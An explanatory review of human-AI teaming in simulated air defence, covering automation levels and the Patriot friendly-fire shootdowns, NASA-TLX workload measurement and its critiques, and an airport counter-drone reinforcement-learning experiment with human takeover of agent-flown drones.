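# Human-AI teams in simulated air defence: how they perform against humans alone and AI alone, and what they demand of the operator

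## The air defence task and the ways to divide it between people and machines

Air defence means finding aircraft, drones and missiles that might threaten a place, working out which of them are hostile, and stopping those before they arrive. Armies protect cities and bases this way, navies protect ships, and some airports have taken on part of the task since cheap drones became common. In a human-AI team, one or more people share this work with software that can itself judge a situation and choose an action. Researchers use simulators to compare such teams with a person alone and the software alone, because a fair comparison isn't possible in a real war. They want to know whether the team stops more attacks and how much of the person's attention the work takes.

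### One engagement, step by step

Air defence follows much the same sequence everywhere: detection, tracking, identification, threat assessment, choice of response, and engagement. There is little time to complete it. MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) on Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, give total flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. Small drones can leave even less time. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) write in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* that operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond. For example, a hypothetical drone flying at 20 metres a second would arrive 50 seconds after a radar first detected it one kilometre away.

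Machines do almost all of the detection, since they can watch every direction at once and do not tire. Software then joins successive radar echoes into a track, a moving point with a position, speed and heading. The operator's job is to notice errors, such as false alarms set off by rain, clutter or birds, or a track that breaks up when a drone drops behind a building. If this takes five seconds, the drone is now 900 metres away.

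Somebody has to establish what the object is and whose it is. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF), and software can sort tracks by size, speed and path. People add what the sensors cannot supply, such as the day's flight schedule or a call to the control tower. Neither source is reliable. Doroftei and her co-authors note that small drones often look like birds to a sensor. A drone that flies itself may also give off no radio signal to recognise. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the American IFF system performed very poorly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an operator takes fifteen seconds to look at the object through a camera, 600 metres of its approach remain.

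*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) divides threat assessment into capability and intent. Capability is what the object could do to the defended place, which the paper describes as fairly easy to judge. Intent is whether the people controlling the object mean to attack. Software can compute the clues to intent (heading, altitude, radar emissions, changes of course) for dozens of tracks at once, but interpreting them is often subjective.

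Choosing a response means matching weapons to threats. A simple procedure takes the threats in order of danger and gives each the best weapon left, but this can leave a threat unopposed when a different assignment would cover them all. For example, if interceptor 1 can reach both intruders and interceptor 2 can reach only the more dangerous one, sending interceptor 1 to the more dangerous intruder leaves the other free. A better procedure considers all the threats together, but ten interceptors and ten intruders already allow ten billion assignments, so this work is better done by a computer. The person's part is to know the rules. In most EU states, according to Doroftei and colleagues, authorised civilians may detect a drone, but only the military or specialised police may act against it, so airport staff may have to respond by calling them.

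If the choice and the order take five seconds, the drone is then 300 metres away and the interceptor has 15 seconds to reach it. On some systems an operator can still abort a missile in flight. Afterwards the crew checks whether the missile hit and, if it missed, repeats the process. This calculation allows no time for a second drone, yet Doroftei and her co-authors recommend testing counter-drone systems with tens of simultaneous tracks.

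### How much the machine decides

The software in many of the newer experiments is an *agent*, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as where to steer a defending drone. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers can write the policy by hand or have the agent learn one through *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The agent plays the scenario repeatedly, gaining reward when it stops an intruder and losing some when one gets through, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to favour the choices that earned more reward.

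*Level of automation* means how much of a decision the machine takes. It can differ from step to step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and let each range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may detect by itself and still need a human hand to fire. For the decision and the action that follows, Roux and van Vuuren use a five-step scale from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley:

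| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Interprets the situation, thinks up options, chooses and acts |
| Advisory | Suggests options | Chooses one, or something else, and carries it out |
| Consensual | Recommends an option and carries it out after a yes | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored | Chooses an option and carries it out unless it receives a veto | Watches, and vetoes if necessary |
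| Fully automated | The whole task | Nothing |

The consensual level is also called *management by consent*, and the monitored level *management by exception*. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires under management by exception but not under management by consent.

Patriot can operate by consent or by exception. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account by a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, describes a semi-automatic mode in which the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. South African doctrine, as Roux and van Vuuren report it, requires consent, so a proposed engagement goes ahead only if the fire control operator sends the order by hand. Waiting for consent takes seconds, and there may not be time for that against a ballistic missile. Hawley is critical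 of the automatic mode but accepts that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. Operating by exception avoids the delay, but the veto is useful only if the operator knows enough to use it.

That knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next is called *situation awareness*. Automation tends to reduce it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Endsley's automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

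The second of Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 shows how this happens. After the first, in which Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, units kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. In effect this turned exception back into consent, since nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

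The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot operators needed more involvement and control, although it accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic design. Hawley doubts that formal control is enough, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Patriot's engagement logic predates learned policies by decades, so its record applies to reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy. However, the crew's difficulties came from not knowing the machine's state, and a learned policy would not obviously make that state easier to see.

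The level of automation can change during a mission. Automation is called *adaptive* when the system makes the change, for instance because the operator is overloaded, and usually *adaptable* when the operator makes it.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Researchers use the word "collaboration" for at least three arrangements, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

- A person acts during the mission. She flies one of the defending drones, or takes over an agent's drone when it heads the wrong way.
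- A person approves machine proposals. The software detects, ranks and recommends, and the person says yes or no.
- A person's corrections train an agent, which then acts alone. During training she watches the agent and overrides its bad choices (this is *policy correction*), and the learning algorithm uses the corrected runs to improve the policy.

When human corrections are used to train an agent, the human contribution ends before the first test attack begins. A high score is then evidence for the training method, not for the value of having a person on duty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an experiment on defending an airport against drones, uses "collaboration" to cover both people who control drones and people who correct a policy, so each of its results needs to be labelled with the role people played.

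The same goes for workload, which experimenters often measure with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. Correcting an agent in training takes effort only during development, while flying drones or approving shots takes effort on every watch.

### Better than whom?

A full experiment has three conditions. In the *human-only* condition people control everything, in the *AI-only* condition agents do, and in the *mixed* condition they share control. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of simulated attacks that the defenders stop. $H$, $A$ and $M$ denote the success rates in the three conditions, respectively.

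*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which the mixed team beats the human alone ($M > H$), from *synergy*, in which it beats both the human alone and the AI alone ($M > \max(H, A)$).

Suppose a human stops 64% of attacks, the AI 80% and the mixed team 75%. The team shows augmentation because it does 11 percentage points better than the human, but not synergy, because it does 5 points worse than the AI. An article that reported only the human and team results would be accurate but would make teaming look like a success.

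A person who can override the agent may make the result worse than the agent's alone. If, in 100 attacks, her overrides stop 3 that the agent would have missed but let through 8 that it would have stopped, the score falls from 80 to 75. For synergy, her overrides must stop more attacks than they let through. This requires that she succeed where the agent fails, and that somebody can tell during the attack which of them is right. The possible gain depends on how often both fail on the same attacks. If they failed independently, both would miss only 0.36 × 0.20, or about 7%, of attacks, and a team that always followed whichever member was right would stop about 93%. If the person stopped only attacks that the agent also stops, the team could not exceed 80% with any interface.

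Experimenters often leave out the AI-only condition. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) surveys experiments with generative AI across many fields, and only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation but not synergy.

Augmentation may still be the right thing to study, because where law or ethics requires a person in the decision, AI alone is not an option and the useful comparison is between a person with AI help and a person without it. Success rate also omits mistaken launches, so a defender that fired at everything in the sky would get a perfect score. Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements in 2003, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, a missed missile could kill thousands and a mistaken launch fewer than ten.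 If an experiment includes no friendly aircraft, a person whose main use is to hold fire cannot improve the score.

### What a simulator gives and takes away

Failure in a simulator harms no one, so researchers can let an untrained agent lose hundreds of times, or let a tired operator miss a drone, and record what happens. They can also send the same attack, with the same number of intruders on the same paths, against the human, the AI and the team, so that none of them scores higher because it faced an easier attack.

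With 100 independent attacks per condition, the 5-point gap between 80% and 75% is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attacks per condition, the standard error drops below 2 points and the gap becomes hard to dismiss. Agents can run a thousand attacks overnight, but people cannot, and one volunteer's attacks are not independent of each other because she learns and tires as she goes. The human-only and mixed scores therefore usually carry more uncertainty than the AI-only score.

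It is harder to quantify what simulation removes. Participants know that nobody will die and that an attack is coming, probably within minutes. Real crews mostly wait. An American general described Patriot duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties per engagement. An experiment that kept that ratio and showed one track every ten seconds would run for over eleven hours before anything hostile appeared. Short, busy sessions probably make human performance look better than it would be on real duty, because participants never get bored enough to stop paying attention.

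The simulations also leave out unfamiliar targets, which probably inflates the AI's results. An agent trained and tested in the same simulator meets only the kinds of intruder that the simulator's designers included. Hawley called Patriot's automatic mode "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He attributes this to a change of surroundings, because engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft and clutter.

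Research on human-machine teams in general has the same weakness. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited bearing on real-world use.

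## How workload is measured

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental and physical capacity a task takes up. It has to be measured separately from the success rate, because two operators can stop the same share of attacks while one has time to spare and the other is barely keeping up and would probably struggle with an extra drone.

Researchers can't observe workload directly, so they ask people to rate it, measure how badly they do at a second task, or record changes in the body. The most common method is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) questionnaire, which NASA researchers, including Hart, developed in the 1980s for aviation. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it. By then researchers were also using it for armoured vehicles, power plants and operating rooms.

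### From six ratings to one score

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on 16 experiments in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. The questionnaire has six scales. Mental, physical and temporal demand concern what the task requires, while performance, effort and frustration concern how the person coped with it. An earlier version also had a fatigue scale, but the developers found it irrelevant to workload, according to the manual that NASA issued with the computer version. That may be right for a short simulator run, but on a long watch tiredness could matter a good deal, and it would affect the score only indirectly.

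The participant does two things:

1. She rates the task. For each scale she marks a point on a line, usually just after finishing. The line has 20 equal intervals and so 21 possible marks, which become scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.
2. She sets the weights. She sees the names of the scales two at a time and picks the one that contributed more to her workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15.

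If $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the overall score is

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i .$$

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which they call the raw score. For example, suppose an operator has just defended a base against simulated drones and answers as follows:

| Scale | What she judges | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
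|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How successful she was, and how satisfied with that (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
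| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated and stressed she felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 / 15 = 64.7 and the raw score is 290 / 6 = 48.3. The weighted score is higher because she gave her highest ratings to the scales she considered most important. The raw score gives physical demand a sixth of the weight, although she never picked it as a source of her workload. Both scores are correct, but they measure workload differently, so a weighted score from one experiment shouldn't be compared with a raw score from another.

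In this example, her weights fall in the same order as her ratings, so 64.7 is the highest score these six ratings can produce. If she had ranked the scales in the opposite order, with physical demand first and time pressure last, the same ratings would have given 32.0.

The performance scale often causes trouble. The other five scales run from low on the left to high on the right, but in the original questionnaire performance runs from good to poor, so that a high number always adds to workload. NASA tells participants in its instructions that this order has confused some people. An operator who thinks she did well and marks 80 where she should have marked 20 raises her raw score by 10 points.

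### Whether the weights are worth collecting

The developers added the weights because people mean different things by workload. Some think mostly of time pressure, and others feel that the workload must have been low if they did well. Weighting was meant to reduce such differences between raters and make the score more sensitive to real changes in the task. Hart found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

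Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, found a flaw in the pairwise comparisons. A participant has to choose one scale from each pair and can't call them equal. If her choices are consistent (whenever she puts A above B and B above C, she also puts A above C), the weights can only be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then counts for a third of the score and the bottom one for nothing, however close in importance she thinks they are.

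This can change the result considerably. Suppose the operator in the example considers five scales equally important and physical demand only slightly less so. She has to answer inconsistently to give the five equal weights. Each then gets a weight of 3 and physical demand gets 0, for a score of 56.0. Virtanen and his co-authors recommend other ways to set weights, such as the Swing method, in which she gives the most important scale 100 points and each of the others as many points, up to 100, as she thinks right. If she gives five scales 100 points and physical demand 90, her score is 49.0, close to the raw 48.3. They accept the raw score only where researchers already know that the six scales matter about equally. That is rarely obvious in air defence, where the operator mostly sits at a screen and physical demand is likely to be low.

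Neither kind of score shows whether an operator has too much to do. A score of 64.7 does not mean that the operator is using 64.7% of their capacity, and there is no agreed "redline" above which people start to fail. Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were a long way from finding one, and Kuo, Morris and colleagues still write in *Synthetic TLX* (2026) that no universal threshold exists. Scores, including those from the airport drone-defence experiment, are therefore most useful for comparing how the same people rate different versions of a task.

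### Objections to the questionnaire

Some critics object that the score mixes the demands of a task with its outcome. The performance scale records how well the operator thinks she did, so bad news can raise her workload score even when the task was the same. If the operator in the example learned that two drones had got through and moved her performance rating from 40 to 80, her raw score would rise by 6.7 points and her weighted score by 5.3. When an experiment compares a successful team with an unsuccessful one, it could therefore count the difference in success twice, once as performance and again as part of any difference in workload.

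Hart includes performance deliberately. She defines workload as the burden that meeting a mission's requirements places on a person, and she counts whether the person can meet them as part of that burden. This is reasonable for describing the whole experience, but it doesn't show whether better performance demanded more of the operator. To find that out, it seems better to leave performance out or to report the six scales separately, as at least 40 of the studies in Hart's survey did. However, Hart complains that when researchers change the scales but keep the name, it becomes hard to tell when the original works. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, are more careful and test whether a shorter version remains valid for pilots in simulators.

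Another objection is to averaging the scales. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) analyse the index by its level of measurement, which determines what arithmetic its numbers permit. An average makes sense only if 10 points represent the same amount on every scale, and nobody has shown that 10 points of frustration equal 10 points of mental demand. Suppose there were only these two scales, and console X scored 70 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, while console Y scored 50 and 48. X would have the higher average, 50 against 49. But if each point of frustration weighed one and a half times as much as a point of mental demand, Y would be the more demanding console.

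The workload scales tend to rise and fall together, which partly answers the question of how to weigh them against each other. Hart takes this as a sign that they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. If so, their exact relative weights matter less.

that settles it, a critic might reply, because people who dislike a task may simply mark every line high. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) note that the original work reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales form a single factor.

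*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* contains a more pragmatic defence, that concepts like workload exist to make predictions and need not correspond to anything real. By that standard, a workload score is useful if it predicts, say, which operators will miss a drone. But Hart reports that ratings only sometimes move with performance, since people can do well through great effort and can find it exhausting to watch a quiet screen.

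The last objection is that people usually rate their workload from memory after the task, so one number covers both a frantic minute and a calm half hour. NASA's manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which people rated their workload at the time and again later while watching a replay. The two sets of ratings correlated highly. This is good evidence for ratings made with a replay, but weaker evidence for ratings made from memory alone. The correlation would still be high if everyone's later ratings were 10 points too low.

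### Second tasks and signals from the body

Other measures do not rely on the operator's memory. In a secondary-task test, the operator tracks drones and also presses a key whenever she hears a tone. If her response slows from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds when more drones appear, the tracking has probably left her less spare capacity. But Kuo and colleagues point out that the extra task can itself add to the workload it is supposed to measure.

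Heart activity, brain signals and eye movements don't require the operator to do anything extra, and a computer can read them continuously. However, Kuo and her colleagues— 

Morris, Cai and Terry found no consensus on which signal of workload is most reliable. Each signal also responds to other things; pupils, for example, widen in dim light. *Real-time neurophysiological and subjective indices of cognitive engagement in high-speed flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) also identifies differences between people as a difficulty in assessing military pilots.

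De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues (2009), in *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, tested eye tracking as a measure of workload in a naval air defence task. Eighteen university students each ran a simplified version of a warship's combat workstation. They had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles, and destroy any that dived towards the ship. Each student played one scenario with too little work (which can also make an operator's attention slip), one with a normal amount and one with too much. The experimenters raised the load by adding tracks and making more of them behave ambiguously.

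Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from 1 to 5, and these ratings clearly separated all three scenarios. An eye tracker below the screen recorded the rest, although technical failures left usable eye data for only 13 people:

| Measure | Too little work | Normal | Too much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pupil diameter | 4.96 mm | 5.07 mm | 5.09 mm |
| Average fixation (how long the eye rests on a track) | 249 ms | 288 ms | 335 ms |

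Fixation time differed significantly between all three scenarios (too little work, normal work and too much). Pupil diameter was smaller with too little work than in the other two scenarios, but it did not distinguish normal work from too much, and a system would need that distinction to help an overloaded operator. The pupil result is also weaker than reported, since De Greef and colleagues give p < .005 but their test statistic with 13 people works out at about p = .04. The length and speed of saccades, the jumps that the eye makes between fixations, did not differ significantly, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a small effect.

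Fixation time looks like the best of these signals, but it has two problems as an alarm. First, it rose by 86 milliseconds from too little work to too much, while the standard deviation among students was about 110 to 130 milliseconds in each scenario. A single cut-off would therefore misjudge many operators, so a system would first have to measure each person's normal fixation time. Second, the busier scenarios also contained more ambiguous tracks, so the students may have looked longer because each track was harder to read.

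### Ratings depend on what came before

Frequent ratings avoid the problem of memory, but what the person was doing a moment earlier still affects them. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm of drones in four colours. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and the participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

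In the study with 16 people, the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones and changed by at most two between clips. People tended to rate the same swarm size as less demanding when the previous swarm had been smaller, and more demanding when it had been larger. For example, people who had just watched 12 drones tended to find 10 more demanding than people who had just watched 10. Accuracy showed no clear pattern. Hunt and colleagues call the higher ratings after a decrease "workload residue", meaning that the effort of the harder clip lingers. Another possible explanation is that people partly repeat the last rating they gave.

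The other study, with 18 people, used jumps of 4 to 16 drones. Jumps of four gave much the same pattern in the ratings. With jumps of eight or more, the pattern disappeared. Accuracy, which had held steady with smaller jumps, fell after large increases and improved slightly after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would push ratings further from the baseline. They found the opposite, but they count it as support for their idea that a big jump shocks people into a mental reset. They report standard errors but no significance tests, so the reset is better treated as a suggestion.

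Hart had already listed such context effects among the known problems of NASA-TLX, and recommended giving people clear reference points and controlling what they do beforehand. A study comparing human-only and mixed teams would therefore need to vary the order of the conditions. If everyone defends the base alone first and with an agent second, the ratings for the mixed team may partly reflect how hard the first session was.

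### Workload and performance in one number

A tool that adds to people's workload may still be worth having if they perform much better with it. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, try to capture this trade-off in a single score:

$$\text{cognitive efficiency} = z_{\text{performance}} - z_{\text{workload}}$$

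Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the average, which puts both quantities on a common scale. A positive score means performance was better than expected for the workload.

Mullins and Fiore measured workload with NASA-TLX, without its performance scale, and measured performance by how long each mission took. Their experiment simulated ground combat, not air defence. Twenty-eight US soldiers formed two teams of 14, and each team fought ten missions over five days. They drove and armed a mix of crewed and robotic combat vehicles and had to get past enemy forces. In half the missions, software alerted them when it might be useful to switch tasks and let them hand tasks to one another.

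Efficiency, measured on a scale in standard deviations, was 0.54 higher with the software (p < .001). One team improved from −0.27 to −0.07 and the other from −0.70 to 0.00, and commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software helped the second team more because its members knew each other less well, but with only two teams, any other difference between them could explain it equally well. There were only twenty missions, and each had a single duration shared by the whole team, so the effective sample is smaller than the count of 28 soldiers implies.

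A more basic limitation is that the formula can give very different teams the same score. A team that is one standard deviation above average on both performance and workload scores 0, and so does a team that is one below average on both. In air defence, an exhausted crew that stopped the attack could therefore score the same as a relaxed crew that let it through. Mullins and Fiore report the combined score but not the change in each part, so their result does not show whether the soldiers finished faster, felt less loaded, or both. Air defence experiments would do better to report performance and workload separately.

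### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

All these methods need people to do the task first. Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI model could forecast people's workload ratings instead. They had 162 people draft an email, shop on a website or question a chatbot to solve a mystery. Participants filled in NASA-TLX after an ordinary version of the task and after two harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, then rated the same tasks. Its forecasts were closest to the participants' ratings when the researchers told it to imagine itself as a human and had it carry out the task before rating it.

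The model's forecasts correlated best with the average human ratings in the chatbot task, at 0.834. This correlation is high partly because it covers all six scales at once, and the model correctly predicted that office work involves little physical demand. Its forecasts were still far too low in the ordinary chatbot task, where its raw score averaged about 17 and people's averaged about 46. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by rescaling the forecasts to fit the human ratings, but this requires collecting human ratings first.

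The model always rated the harder versions above the ordinary one, as people did, but it was less reliable at telling which of the harder versions was worse. On the shopping website, people found it more tiring when product names stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over a picture than when the purchase had more complicated rules. The model rated the complicated rules as more tiring, and its written reasons did not mention the hidden names. A designer choosing between two air defence consoles would need to know about this kind of annoyance. The study included no task in which people had only seconds to act, so there is no evidence yet that such forecasts would work for a drone attack.

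## Airport drone defence: the simulator and how a person takes over a drone

In the airport study, five defending drones try to stop one intruder before it reaches a restricted zone. A person can direct the defenders, trained agents can fly them, or the agents can fly while a person corrects them. Researchers at the University of Alberta developed the experiment with AI Redefined (a Montreal software company), the defence firm Thales and other partners. An early version appeared in the workshop paper *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023). The preprint *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* followed in December 2023, then Islam's master's thesis in 2024 and an article in *Neural Computing and Applications* in 2025.

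### The simulated airport

The simulator is a two-dimensional map, six kilometres on each side. The defending team has five fixed-wing drones, a ground radar and a ground control station. To stop the intruder, one of these drones has to come within 10 metres of it and use a countermeasure such as an electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics.

All the drones have the same top speed, 10 metres a second, so a defender chasing from behind can't catch an intruder that flies straight at top speed. The defender has to get ahead of the intruder, or cut the corner when it turns, so whoever steers the defender has to predict where the intruder is going.

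The radar searches once a second and has a 95% chance of detecting an intruder within its range, so it misses about five times in a 100-second approach. The intruder can move 10 metres during each miss. This hardly matters when the intruder is far away, but a defender's reach is also 10 metres, so a miss just before an interception could make it fail. Islam and colleagues added these missed detections, and noise in the measured positions, on the advice of defence experts.

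Each run of the simulation, or episode, starts with the defenders at random places in a circle of 200 metres' radius near the zone. The intruder starts in a similar circle 1,000 metres away, which is about 100 seconds of direct flight. It then follows waypoints, which are points on the map that a drone has to fly to. There are two scenarios:

- In the simple scenario, the intruder passes three fixed waypoints, 200 metres apart.
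- In the complex scenario, it passes one waypoint, which the simulator picks at random for each episode from a 200-metre circle between the two sides.

The complex scenario has fewer waypoints but is harder, because an agent can't learn the route in advance. Nothing suggests that the intruder dodges in either scenario, although the preprint describes an enemy that plans its attacks with knowledge of the defenders' strategy.

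To explain why airports need people in the loop, Islam and colleagues imagine an AI system mistaking a police patrol near the perimeter for an intruder, when a human operator would recognise it. Each episode in their simulator contains one hostile drone and no police patrols or harmless drones, so the person can help only by directing the defenders better. In the thesis, Islam also acknowledges that the simulated dynamics differ noticeably from real defence, and that getting physical drones to work and communicate would be much harder than training them in simulation.

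### What the agents learn

The simulator's full specification gives each defender nine controls, including its speed, the direction of its camera, and whether to use the pulse, jam the intruder's radio link or feed it false GPS signals. The agents in the experiment learned to control only their turning. At each step an agent must turn one way or the other, so it can't fly straight, although it can come close by alternating.

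An agent bases this choice on 12 numbers. Four give its position relative to the intruder (if detected) and to the centre of the restricted zone, each as a distance along two axes. The other eight give the same information for the two previous steps, so the agent can work out how these distances are changing. If the intruder was 300 metres away, then 290, then 280, the gap is closing by 10 metres a step.

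None of the 12 numbers describes the other defenders, so an agent can't tell whether a teammate is already blocking the intruder's route. A person looking at the map can see all five drones at once, which is probably her clearest advantage over the agents.

The team earns a reward of +1 if any defender stops the intruder and −1 if the intruder enters the zone. An untrained agent would learn slowly from this alone, because it would make many turns before finding out whether they were any good. Islam and colleagues therefore add a *shaping reward* at every step:

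$$R_I \propto d_{t-1} - d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the defender and the intruder at step $t$. A defender that closes from 300 metres to 285 gains reward proportional to 15, and one that drifts from 300 to 310 loses reward proportional to 10. It can't build up reward by flying back and forth, because moving away cancels the reward it gained by approaching.

Islam and colleagues cite a theorem that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem requires multiplying $d_t$ by the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The published formula leaves out $\gamma$, which is 0.99 in this experiment. This omission creates a small extra incentive to stay close to the intruder, which probably does little harm in this task.

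The learning algorithm is a *dueling double deep Q-network*, or D3QN. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is a forecast of the total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as it can. A small neural network takes the 12 numbers as input and produces one Q-value for each turn. The agent normally chooses the turn with the higher value. Early in training it chooses at random to explore, and it does this less often as training goes on.

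The algorithm improves the forecasts by comparing each one with a target that uses what happened next:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the new situation. The method is "double" because the current network, $\theta$, picks the best next turn, while an older copy of it, $\theta^-$, estimates what that turn is worth. If one network did both, it would tend to pick whichever turn it had overvalued. For example, if both turns are really worth 0.5 but the network estimates them at 0.6 and 0.4, using the higher value makes the target too high. The older copy has somewhat different errors, so it is less likely to overvalue the same turn.

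The "dueling" part splits each Q-value into the value of the situation, $V(s)$, and the advantage of one action over the average action, $A(s,a)$. When the intruder is still 900 metres away, either turn may lead to much the same result. The network can then learn how good the situation is without learning it separately for each turn.

Training pools the experience of all five defenders. During an attack, though, each agent acts only on its own 12 numbers.

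### Learning from demonstrations

Deep reinforcement learning can take millions of steps of trial and error, so Islam and colleagues also gave their agents demonstrations to learn from. Some came from an agent they had already trained. Others came from 11 people, who supplied 500 by controlling the defenders and another 500 by correcting a trained agent.

The researchers kept only the episodes that the defenders won. People in full control won about 64% of episodes in the complex scenario, so 500 wins would take about 780 episodes, or 71 per person. This is a little puzzling, because participants were told to play only 30 to 40. Some may have played many more.

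A person directs a drone by setting waypoints, whereas an agent can only steer it by turning. The researchers therefore had to convert each human recording into the agent's format, a series of situations, each paired with a turn.

The algorithm then trains on batches of 64 steps. About 30% of each batch comes from demonstrations and the rest from the agent's own attempts. Raising the share of demonstrations to 50% or 70% made no significant difference in a test with agent demonstrations. The original method first trains the agent on demonstrations alone, but Islam and colleagues left out that stage to keep the comparison between their agents fair.

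For the demonstrated steps, the algorithm adds a penalty called a *margin loss*:

$$J_E = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action that the demonstrator took. The margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the demonstrator turned left in some situation, and the agent values left at 0.5 and right at 0.3. Adding the margin raises right to 1.1, so the loss is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, even though the agent already values left more. The loss falls to zero only when left is ahead by at least 0.8.

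That gap is wide when a win is worth only 1. The margin loss therefore strongly favours the demonstrated turn, even where both turns are about equally good or where the demonstrator made a mistake in an episode she went on to win. The rest of the training works against this, because the algorithm also adjusts the Q-values to fit the rewards that followed.

### How a takeover works

The person, the agents and the simulator communicate through Cogment, an open-source platform from AI Redefined. *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs* (El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) describes how Cogment sends observations from the simulator to the agents, sends their commands back, and records what everyone does. People can use Cogment to record demonstrations, fly alongside trained agents in a test, or take part while agents are still learning.

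Cogment can give each drone several controllers, ranked by priority. If two of them issue commands, the drone follows the one with the higher priority. The human operator ranks above the trained agent, so she can take over at any moment.

She doesn't steer the drone directly. El Moujtahid and colleagues leave low-level flight control to software, on the assumption that a computer will do it faster than a person. A takeover goes like this:

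1. The operator watches a map of the airport from above. It shows the defenders, their detection ranges, the ground radar and the intruder once the sensors have found it.
2. She decides that one defender is going the wrong way. She selects it with a right click and places a waypoint with a left click, where she expects the intruder to pass.
3. Cogment takes the drone away from the trained agent and gives it to a simple path-following program, which flies to the waypoint by the shortest route that the drone's dynamics allow. The other four drones stay with their agents.
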